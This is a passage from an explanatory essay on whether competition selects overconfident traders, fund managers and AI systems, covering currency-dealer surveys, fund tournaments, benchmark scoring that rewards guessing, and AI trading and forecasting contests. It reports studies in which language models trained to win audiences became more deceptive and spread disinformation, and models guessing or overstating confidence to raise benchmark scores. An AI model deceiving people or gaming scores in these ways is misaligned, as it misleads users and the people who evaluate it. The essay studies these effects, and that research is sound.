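After four wins the trader overestimates his ability, which leads him to trust his next forecast too much (overprecision). If he had lost four times, he would have had no wins to take credit for and would put his chance of being skilled at 6%, the same as a calibrated trader would. A bank that kept only the traders with four wins would have an overconfident staff, although none of them was overconfident when hired and overconfidence did not help any of them win.

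More experience can correct the error. After ten wins and ten losses, the calibrated trader puts the chance that she is skilled at 5%, and the other trader puts his at 26%. After 20 of each, the figures are 0.3% and 11%. But an unskilled trader who was right half the time would tend to become more and more certain of his skill if he treated each win as evidence more than a third stronger than it is.

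Counting only realized gains and losses, as investors did in experiments by Gödker and colleagues, can have the same effect. Suppose an investor holds five shares that have risen and five that have fallen, and sells four of the winners and one of the losers. Under the assumptions of the example above, all ten results would give him a 19% chance of being skilled, but counting only the five he sold would raise it to 72%, even if he gave his wins no extra credit.

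Fund managers' trading gives the learning explanation some support. Puetz and Ruenzi (2011), in *Overconfidence Among Professional Investors*, found that managers of equity funds trade more after their funds have done well. Gervais and Odean's model predicts this, and it is hard to explain if overconfidence is a fixed trait. But trading is an uncertain guide to beliefs. Glaser and Weber (2007) measured investors' attitudes directly and found that excessive trading was associated mainly with overrating one's success. Wang and colleagues did not find that overprecise participants traded more, although in theory such people should trade too much. Fund managers who do well also receive new money from investors, and they have to trade to invest it.

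### Currency dealers with up to 30 years of experience

Oberlechner and Osler (2012), in *Survival of Overconfidence in Currency Markets*, tested Friedman's argument on foreign exchange dealers, the bank employees who set prices in the currency market. They concluded that the market does not drive out overconfident dealers, and that experienced dealers are as overconfident as junior ones. An earlier version, *Overconfidence in Currency Markets* (2009), gives detailed figures.

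The survey went to dealing banks across North America in June 2002, and 416 dealers completed it, a response rate of 38.5%. They had strong reasons to judge markets well. Their annual bonuses, typically more than $100,000, depended largely on their own trading profits, and they could be fired for losing money. Some were trainees just out of college, while others had traded for up to 30 years.

Each dealer forecast the dollar's exchange rate against five currencies for December 2002 and June 2003, giving a range for each rate with 90% confidence. Such ranges should miss the actual rate about 10% of the time, but these missed 39% of the time in December and 76% in June. As with the finance chiefs' forecasts, the misses were not independent, so an unusual year could have made even well-judged ranges fail.

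Oberlechner and Osler therefore also compared the width of each range with the width implied by a statistical model of past volatility. If the group had been well calibrated, about half of its ranges would have been wider than the model's. Almost all were narrower, and on average they were about half as wide as they should have been. If exchange rates follow a bell curve, 90% ranges that are half the correct width will miss about 41% of the time, which is close to the December figure. The larger number of misses in June was probably due more to the dollar's movements than to greater overprecision.

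The dealers also put too much faith in their forecasts. Exchange rates are so hard to predict that a forecast of no change is usually the most accurate. Yet fewer than 4% of the dealers' forecasts were within an average day's movement of the current rate, and their typical errors were usually more than twice those of a no-change forecast. Even proprietary traders, who speculate with the bank's own money and often hold positions for a month or more, did worse than the no-change forecast for almost every currency and date.

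The dealers' ranges did not improve with experience.

| Dealers' trading experience | How much too narrow their ranges were | How far they rated themselves above their superior's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 years | 46% | 0.50 points |
| 9 to 14 years | 47% | 0.47 points |
| 15 years or more | 50% | 0.65 points |

The last column compares ratings on a seven-point scale. Three quarters of the dealers called themselves more successful than average, about 14 times as many as called themselves less successful. The head traders and treasurers, at the top of the hierarchy, appeared to be the most overconfident group on both measures. Their ranges were about 62% too narrow, and they rated themselves 1.13 points higher than their superiors rated them, compared with 0.41 points for trainees and junior traders.

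This pattern would be expected if promotion favored overconfident people, but the differences between ranks were not statistically significant. A simpler explanation for the gap in ratings is that dealers compared themselves with other currency traders in general, while their superiors compared them with people of the same rank and similar responsibilities. An average head trader may well be more successful than most traders, so he might reasonably rate himself 5 or 6. His superior would rate him 4, and he would count as overconfident. The widths of the ranges are better evidence because they do not depend on a comparison group.

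Proprietary trading offers another possible test, because dealers consider it a highly desirable job. Banks usually fill these posts with experienced dealers, and good forecasting improves a dealer's chance of getting one. Proprietary traders were significantly more overconfident than salespeople on both measures. But salespeople have a different job, and many had probably never competed for a proprietary post, so selection may not explain the difference.

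### Professionals and amateurs

Oberlechner and Osler cite a 2005 study by Glaser, Langer and Weber, which found that investment bankers were more overconfident than laypeople when analyzing financial markets. This suggests that neither competition nor experience removes overconfidence. In a 1972 experiment, statisticians predicted share prices more accurately than stock market experts, and business students did better than their teachers.

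Professionals in some other fields are well calibrated. Oberlechner and Osler mention weather forecasters and champion bridge players. They also cite a 2003 study by the economist John List, in which overconfidence among traders of sports memorabilia faded with experience. Weather forecasters probably benefit from prompt, clear feedback on thousands of similar predictions. A currency dealer who expects the dollar to rise over the next year must wait a year to find out, and can then blame a wrong forecast on a war or a central bank.

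Bankers could be more overconfident than laypeople because overconfident people choose banking, because banks hire or keep them, or because banking makes them so. Studies of who enters the field help only a little in deciding among these explanations. Reuben and colleagues followed Chicago MBA students and found that overplacement did not predict who went into finance, which counts against self-selection in that group. But they did not measure overprecision, the error that matters most in the models of survival. A senior currency trader told Oberlechner and Osler that traders have to get over their losses quickly, and people who cannot may leave the job. That would keep overconfident people in the market even if their trades earned no more than anyone else's.

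### The contest among funds

Fund managers compete in something close to a promotion contest. Investors put much of their new money into the funds at the top of the annual rankings, and a manager's company usually earns a fee on all the money in the fund. A manager in the middle of the rankings may therefore gain more by rising to the top than they would lose by falling to the bottom.

Suppose that halfway through the year a manager is five percentage points short of the return he needs for a top ranking. If his results relative to other funds have a standard deviation of 6 points over the remaining months, he has a 20% chance of making up the difference. If he raises the standard deviation to 10 points, his chance increases to 31%. A manager five points above the mark should reduce risk instead, because the same increase in standard deviation would cut her chance of staying there from 80%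 to 69%.

*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) looked for this behavior in 334 growth-oriented American funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year then increased their volatility more than funds that were ahead, and the difference grew as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

Later studies qualified this finding. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the pattern disappeared when he used daily returns, and attributed the earlier result to the difficulty of measuring volatility from a few monthly returns. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that mid-year losers took more risk than winners after rising markets, when managers had more to gain from attracting money, but less after falling markets, when managers were more worried about losing their jobs. This fits the earlier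 example of 1,000 managers, in which picking a few winners favored risk-takers and removing the worst performers penalized them.

None of this requires overconfidence. A manager who is behind has good reason to gamble even if she knows the odds perfectly, as did Hvide and Kristiansen's weak candidates and the finance professionals who fell behind in a laboratory ranking. Researchers could partly separate desperate managers from overprecise ones by looking at funds that were not behind. A calibrated manager with a comfortable lead should reduce her risk, while an overprecise one may intend to but will tend to take more risk than he realizes, whether he is ahead or behind.

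The fund contest also differs from promotion inside a company because investors can see some of the risk. Most funds publish a price every day, so anyone can work out how much their returns have varied, whereas a company board may see only whether a project succeeded. Overconfident managers would gain nothing from their wider spread of results if investors penalized volatile funds enough, but they would attract much more than their share of the new money if investors just bought the top few percent of funds. But a fund can hide its risk for years, for instance by insuring others against rare disasters, which brings in small, steady profits until a disaster happens.

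### Selection or learning

As with promotions, selection implies that future winners were already more overconfident before they won, while learning implies that they became so by winning. In a market, selection also implies that more overconfident newcomers are more likely to stay or to gain control of more money. Friedman's argument predicts instead that they will leave sooner or learn to be less overconfident.

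Oberlechner and Osler's survey is good evidence against the strong form of Friedman's argument, since dealers with 15 or more years of experience were still highly overprecise. It is weaker evidence on the other two explanations, because Oberlechner and Osler questioned each dealer only once and could not include anyone who had left. Overconfident dealers might survive better while experience makes each of them less overconfident, and the two effects could cancel out.

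Such a survey could miss even a steady survival advantage for overprecise dealers. Suppose half of all new dealers give ranges that are 60% too narrow and the other half give ranges that are 30% too narrow, for an average of 45%. If 10% of the first group and 12% of the second leave each year, the first group will make up 58% of those who remain after 15 years. The average range will then be 47.5% too narrow. That increase of 2.5 percentage points is smaller than the survey's standard error for its most experienced dealers, which was about 5 points.

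An effect of learning could also go undetected, because Gervais and Odean expect overconfidence to rise early in a career and then fade. A group of dealers with up to eight years of experience may include both the rise and part of the decline. Dealers aged 30 or under rated themselves 0.23 points higher than their superiors rated them, compared with 0.46 to 0.64 points in the older age groups. That would fit an early rise, but these differences were not statistically significant either, and the widths of the dealers' ranges showed no such pattern.

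Wang and colleagues measured the same people before and after trading, so their experiment avoids the problem of missing data on people who leave. They found no systematic effect of market exposure on overconfidence, which supports neither Friedman's hope that markets teach people better judgment nor the idea that trading makes them more overconfident. However, a session of 14 paid trading periods is much shorter than a career, and an average over all participants could hide a rise among the winners and a fall among the losers. Puetz and Ruenzi followed managers after real successes, but they observed trading instead of beliefs.

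Banks could test the explanations by asking new recruits, before their first trade, to give ranges for many different prices. They already record each trader's daily profits, position limits and date of departure. If the recruits who gave the narrowest ranges later received the largest limits without earning higher average profits, that would indicate a selection effect. If ranges narrowed only after good years, success would be the better explanation.

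## Whether contests among AI systems would select overconfident ones

Organizations often choose AI systems by comparing their results, much as a bank compares traders. Developers test several versions of a system and release one, and customers consult public rankings. These contests could favor overconfident systems for some of the same reasons that promotion contests could favor overconfident people. However, a tester can run the same system thousands of times and read everything it produces, which a board can't do with a manager.

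An AI system can be overconfident even if it doesn't have beliefs like a person's. If it assigns each answer a 90% chance of being right but only 60% are right, it is overprecise. A system told to answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right is also overprecise if 40% of its answers are wrong.

### The conditions for selection

Goel and Thakor's mechanism needs few winners, noisy results, risk that the judge cannot see, and candidates who differ in how much risk they take.

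Contests among AI systems usually have few winners. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains that one large prize attracts more attention than many small ones and costs less to pay out. Netflix once offered $1 million for the algorithm that best predicted how its users would rate films. Recruiters have used Kaggle, a site that runs machine learning competitions, to find the developers of the best models. A company that buys the top-ranked system also picks one winner from many.

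Results are noisy too, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time and a trading system's profit depends on the market. But testers can average much of this noise away. Suppose system A's results average 0.5 with a spread of 1, and system B's average 0 with a spread of 3, so that B is both worse and riskier. If results follow bell curves, B wins this often:

| Results that the tester compares | B beats a single A | B comes first against nine A's |
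|---|---|---|
| One run each | 44% | 26% |
| Averages of 25 runs | 21% | 10% |
| Averages of 100 runs | 6% | 2% |

In a contest of ten systems with one run each, B wins more than 20% of the time, compared with an equal share of 10%. With 100 runs each, it almost never wins. If B were as good as A on average, more runs would not reduce its chance of winning, because the spreads of A's and B's average results would shrink in proportion. But choosing B would then do little harm to someone who cared only about average results.

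Running many copies of a system averages out luck only if the luck differs between copies, and copies trading in a live market over the same period face the same price movements. Suppose market movements cause eight ninths of the variance in each system's results, and random variation in the system's own choices causes the rest. A tester could average the results of 100 copies of each system over the same two weeks. If A's and B's market luck were unrelated, B would still beat A 43% of the time, compared with 44% for single copies. Replaying past markets would provide more price histories, but a language model's training data may include how those markets moved.

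Risk is easier to see in AI systems than in managers because testers usually have a record of every answer or trade. They can count wrong answers separately from refusals, or calculate how much a trading system borrowed. The risk stays hidden mainly when the published ranking leaves it out.

Systems with equal knowledge can also differ widely in the risks they take. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, compared two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each gave correct responses on 38.8% of the subjects, so a ranking by correct answers would show a tie. But Llama made something up on 30.0% and declined to answer on the remaining 31.2%, while Gemma made something up on 58.7% and declined on 2.5%.

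### Benchmarks that reward guessing

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks encourage systems to guess, and therefore to hallucinate, which means producing plausible but false statements. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine marked responses only as right or wrong and gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. If a system has no information about someone's birthday, guessing a date gives it a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" gives it no chance.

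*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes the same problem in four widely used benchmarks. It adds that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess scores better on average than declining to answer. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a system that knew half the answers would score 50 if it declined the rest and an average of 62.5 if it guessed at them.

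Suppose system A gets 68 of 100 questions right and 32 wrong, while system B gets 62 right and abstains on the other 38. A wins on accuracy. If both can reliably answer only the same 62 questions, A leads because it guessed on the other 38 and got 6 right.

Unlike extra risk in Goel and Thakor's contest, guessing on an accuracy test raises the average score, so it helps even against a single equal rival. If each guess has a 6 in 38 chance of being right, A would fail to beat B only when all 38 guesses missed, which would happen about once in 700 tests. Longer tests and repeated runs would make A's victory more certain, because they reduce the effect of luck while still rewarding guessing.

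Testers can correct the score by penalizing errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A system that has a probability *p* of being right can expect to gain

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *L*

by answering. This is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the tester should therefore set

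*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

The table shows how this affects A and B.

| Confidence above which answering pays | Penalty for an error | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 68 | 62 |
| 16% | 0.19 | 62 | 62 |
| 50% | 1 | 36 | 62 |
| 75% | 3 | −28 | 62 |
| 90% | 9 | −220 | 62 |

B wins once an error costs more than 0.19 points, or 6 divided by 32. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

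A harsher penalty isn't always better. Suppose a third system gets 75 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and abstains on 15. It beats B if the penalty for an error is 1 point, but loses if the penalty is more than 1.3. Someone looking for ideas to check later might reasonably prefer the third system, while someone looking up drug doses might prefer B. Very harsh penalties could lead a company to choose a system that rarely answers. In the *KGHaluBench* tests, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which limits how useful they are.

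### How penalties change the rankings of real systems

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model ranked higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors. A penalty of just over 0.04 points per error would have reversed the ranking.

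Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, repeated the comparison on all 4,326 questions. They also ran it with instructions telling the models to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
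| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. It therefore scored lower on the ordinary test because it abstained more often. An organization that chose the model with the higher accuracy on the ordinary test would have picked the one that did worse when both had the same reason to guess.

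GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong. Telling it to guess made it answer another 61.7% of the questions but raised the share of all questions it got right by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it got about 9% of the extra questions right.

Kalai and colleagues then tested four larger models in February 2026, all of which now have newer versions. Without a penalty for errors, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both scored 0.49, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.37. A penalty of 1 point per error left Gemini first with 0.43 but moved Claude from last to second with 0.07, ahead of GPT-5 with 0.05 and Grok with 0.02. The last three scores are close, and the researchers used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison of the models.

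The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a developer would adopt a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This cut wrong answers from 28–47% of questions to 9–20%. It also reduced every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved the average score of all four models at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

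Some newer tests already penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100. With this penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, a system raises its expected score by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the earlier example, system A would score 36 and system B 62.

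The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of this test's questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all the questions. If the second is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and would score about 20 (57 minus 37). A model that got 50% right but answered 36% of the rest wrongly, the rate the site gives for Claude Opus 4.7, would score 32 (50 minus 18). This is only a rough illustration, because the site is a secondary source and its accuracy figures for the rival models look unreliable.

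### When guessing is overconfidence

A system that guesses isn't overconfident if it reports its doubt. Suppose a system names a year for some event and adds that it is only 20% sure. If such answers are right one time in five, the system is calibrated. An accuracy test would give it the same credit as a system that named the same year with complete certainty. Accuracy tests therefore select for guessing but not, by themselves, for hiding doubt.

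A system trained to answer every question, and never rewarded for expressing doubt, may both guess and overstate its confidence. To find out whether it does, testers have to record its stated confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions, reports how far systems' stated confidence differs from their accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed it, most models had errors above 70% on this measure, and none answered more than 30% of the questions correctly.

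As with human forecasters, good calibration doesn't guarantee knowledge. A system that was always wrong and gave every answer a 0% chance of being right would have no calibration error.

The tests with stated penalties give better evidence of overprecision. When an error loses 3 points, a system should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, and when an error loses 9 points, only if it is more than 90% likely. Without the safeguard, all four large models abstained more as the penalty rose, but their average scores were negative at both penalties, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at the 3-point penalty means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. The models were therefore overprecise about their own answers, even though the stated penalties gave them a clear reason to be cautious.

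AI systems can make confident errors before anyone compares them, so their overconfidence doesn't show that contests caused it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that this process produces errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to make up at least about 20% of birthdays after pretraining.

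Later training could add overconfidence, much as traders can become overconfident by learning from their successes. Developers often reward a model for correct answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of training on GSM8K, a set of math problems, where a wrong answer and an admission of uncertainty both earn nothing. The model could learn to guess even without competing against other models. Selection would strengthen this tendency if the developer then trained several versions and kept the one that guessed most.

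If overconfidence comes from choosing among finished versions of a system, a developer could correct it by changing the test used to choose. If it comes from training, the developer must also change the training rewards. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that changing a benchmark's scoring rules changes training only where the benchmark is also used as training data.

### Winning votes and audiences

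In other contests, judges choose the response they prefer. Judges who can't check the facts may prefer a confident answer, as the judges in Ronay and colleagues' experiments preferred confident people. Even a slight preference could decide a ranking. If judges chose the more confident of two equally accurate systems 55% of the time, that system would win a contest of 1,000 independent votes about 99.9% of the time. As with accuracy tests, adding votes would reduce the effect of luck but not the bias.

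*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that training on human preferences rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, but the paper takes this as a premise and does not measure it.

Automatic judges may have a similar bias. WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, uses language models to grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair response with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues point out that an honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a response containing hallucinations. They also cite evidence that language-model graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers to math problems.

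In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. They used simulated customers, voters and social media users.

| Setting | Gain with the audience | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
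| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

These changes occurred even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The experiment supports the idea that competing for approval can make systems less reliable. But it measured deception, which differs from overconfidence. A salesman who praises a product he knows will break is lying, but he may have judged the product accurately. Real people might also respond differently from simulated ones, particularly if they later find out that a claim was false.

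Calibration training would do little about deliberate deception, which doesn't come from poor judgment. To tell deception from overconfidence, researchers could privately ask each model how likely its claims were to be true, before and after training on the contest. If its private estimates stayed accurate while its advertisements became less accurate, the contest would have favored deception, but if the estimates also became too high, it would have favored overconfidence.

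### Trading contests

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, comes closer to the situation of human traders. In its first season, six language models each received the same instructions and $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. According to AI World, the season ran from October 18 to November 3, 2025, and the goal was the highest risk-adjusted return. But the standings in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* list account balances, which are not adjusted for risk.

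Qwen3 Max finished first with $12,231, a 22% profit, and DeepSeek second with $10,489. The other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money. Together, the six turned $60,000 into about $42,300, an average loss of 30%.

The winner also depended on the closing date. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, written during the season, puts DeepSeek in the lead with a 46% gain. DeepSeek ended the season up 5%, so it must have lost about 28% of its money in between. Only a trader taking large risks could lose that much in less than three weeks. If the season had ended on the earlier date, DeepSeek would have won, and the gains from its risk-taking would have looked like skill.

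The six models also differed in how often they bet on falling prices. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini did so more often than the others, while Claude rarely did. When traders differ in this way, whether prices rise or fall over two weeks can determine much of the ranking.

Grok 4.20 won the follow-up season with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four competitions, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. Aigazine reported that shortly after the season ended, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the leaders of the first season, had each lost about 40% of their starting money. Such losses would be expected if luck had played a large part in their earlier success. But the second season also used different instructions and a different market, and two models over two short seasons are too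 small a sample to show whether luck was the reason.

Grok's four profits are better evidence of skill than one would be, but they aren't four independent successes, because all the competitions took place in the same two weeks. A system that happened to favor the right shares in one competition could easily have favored them in the others.

None of these results shows whether the winners were overconfident. A system may take large risks because it underestimates them or because it was instructed to. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, describes a version of the second season called monk mode, in which the instructions stressed preserving capital and trading less. The same model could therefore be cautious in one competition and bold in another even if its forecasts stayed the same. To test for overprecision, the organizers could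 ask each system for price ranges before it trades, as banks could with new recruits, and check whether those with the narrowest ranges took the largest positions.

### Forecasting contests and the incentive to exaggerate

Forecasting contests can measure confidence directly, because entrants give probabilities. They usually rank forecasters by a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score when she reports what she really thinks. One example is the quadratic rule,

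score = 1 − (*y* − *x*)²,

where *y* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule encourages honesty if the organizer pays each forecaster according to her score, but not if only the top scorer wins anything.

Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first scores higher only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she instead reports 95%, she scores higher whenever the event happens, so her estimated chance of winning rises to 80%, while her expected score falls slightly, from 0.84 to about 0.82.

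She exaggerates on purpose, so she isn't overprecise. But a forecaster who sincerely believed the event was 95% likely would submit the same number and win just as often. As with economists' bold forecasts, the numbers alone don't show which kind of forecaster has won. The same is true of AI systems. A developer might deliberately adjust a calibrated system's forecasts to win, or might keep whichever version won without noticing that its forecasts were too extreme.

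Some contestants act on this incentive. The winner of Kaggle's 2017 competition to predict college basketball results said that he had modeled both the games and his rivals' likely entries. He then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, the places that won prizes.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give forecasters a strict reason to be honest if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They therefore add chance. Their method turns the forecasters' scores into probabilities of winning and draws the winner by lottery. For two forecasters and the quadratic rule, a lottery of this kind can give each one a chance of

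½ + ½ · (own score − rival's score).

Her rival's score doesn't depend on what she reports, so her best way to win is to maximize her own expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. In the example, she would now put her chance of winning at 50.5% if she honestly reported 80%, and at 49.4% if she exaggerated and reported 95%.

Like the lottery among finalists in Berger and colleagues' experiment, this method sometimes fails to select the best candidate. With only one event to predict, the more accurate forecaster wins the forecasting lottery only slightly more often than the other. Witkowski and colleagues reduce this problem by running a separate lottery for every event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, provided that learning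 about one event would not change their forecast of another.

This version could suit AI systems well, since they can make many forecasts. If one system's average score is 0.04 higher than its rival's, it wins each lottery 52% of the time. Over 100 independent events it would win the prize about 66% of the time, and over 1,000 events about 90%. Finding 1,000 independent events would be harder than getting the systems to forecast them, because a single election or war can affect many questions.

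An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time in September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points. Dividing the prize this way gives entrants less incentive to exaggerate than giving it all to the winner would, although a startup that wants publicity may still care mainly about coming first.

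Dividing a prize in proportion to scores can also distort forecasts, but toward less likely outcomes. Suppose hundreds of honest forecasters think an event is 80% likely, and the organizer uses the quadratic rule. Each scores 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The total score is lower if it doesn't happen, so each point then earns a larger share of the prize. A forecaster would therefore maximize their expected share by reporting 60%. With many questions, the total score varies less and the distortion shrinks. Sharing the prize doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, though the effect in a real contest depends on how it awards points.

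Contest results don't show whether the winning systems are well calibrated. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author has worked with the forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches and notes that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Preseen came third in the spring contest but missed the top five in the one that ended in September. Metaculus (2026) has launched FutureEval, a benchmark that assesses calibration as well as accuracy and includes contests for AI systems with $175,000 in prizes a year. Developers and customers could use such a benchmark to check whether the systems that win prizes are also the best calibrated.

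Betting markets reward profit instead. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that a co-founder of Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, which is equivalent to doubling the money almost 16 times. Over a shorter period, FutureSearch, which came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio.

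Such a spectacular return could come from excellent forecasts, large bets or both. Suppose two bettors each start with $35 and make 100 even-money bets, each with a 60% chance of winning. Their money would grow fastest in the long run if they staked 20% of it each time, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A calibrated bettor following this rule stakes 20%, while an overprecise one, who thinks each bet has a 70% chance of winning, stakes 40%.

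With a typical 60 wins, the calibrated bettor ends up with about $260 and the overprecise one with about $27. But the overprecise bettor has a 4.0% chance of reaching $35,000, compared with 0.5% for the calibrated one. If the two kinds of bettor were equally common, about nine in ten of those who reached $35,000 would be overprecise, even though most overprecise bettors lose money. The Kalshi return alone doesn't show which kind of betting produced it.

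Investors who hear mainly about record returns should therefore find out how much the bettor staked and how many similar systems failed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a founder who said his company was beating the stock market by 25%, and adds that this could be luck. Founders whose systems lost everything have less reason to publicize their results.

### A more direct test of selection

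Kalai and colleagues' comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini comes closest to a direct test of selection. It shows that a common ranking method can place the system that guesses more on top, and that the order reverses when both guess. But the comparison covered only two systems, and nobody used the ranking to choose between them. It also measured how willing each model was to answer, not whether its stated confidence matched its accuracy.

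A fuller experiment could follow the design outlined earlier for people, with 20 versions of one model as the contestants. Researchers would adjust five of them to give overly narrow ranges and leave the rest calibrated, without changing the information available to any of them. They can't do this with people, who differ in many ways besides confidence.

Researchers would first check whether the altered versions won more than their 25% share of the contests. They could then have these versions choose projects with lower average returns, and compare results averaged over increasing numbers of runs. If the theory is right, the altered versions should win less often as the number of runs grows.

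Such tests need not be expensive. The four-model experiment used thousands of questions and several penalties, and cost $2,779. It would be harder to make versions of a model that differ only in confidence, because training a model to give narrower ranges could also change its knowledge or its preference for risky projects. Researchers would have to check for both changes before the contests began.
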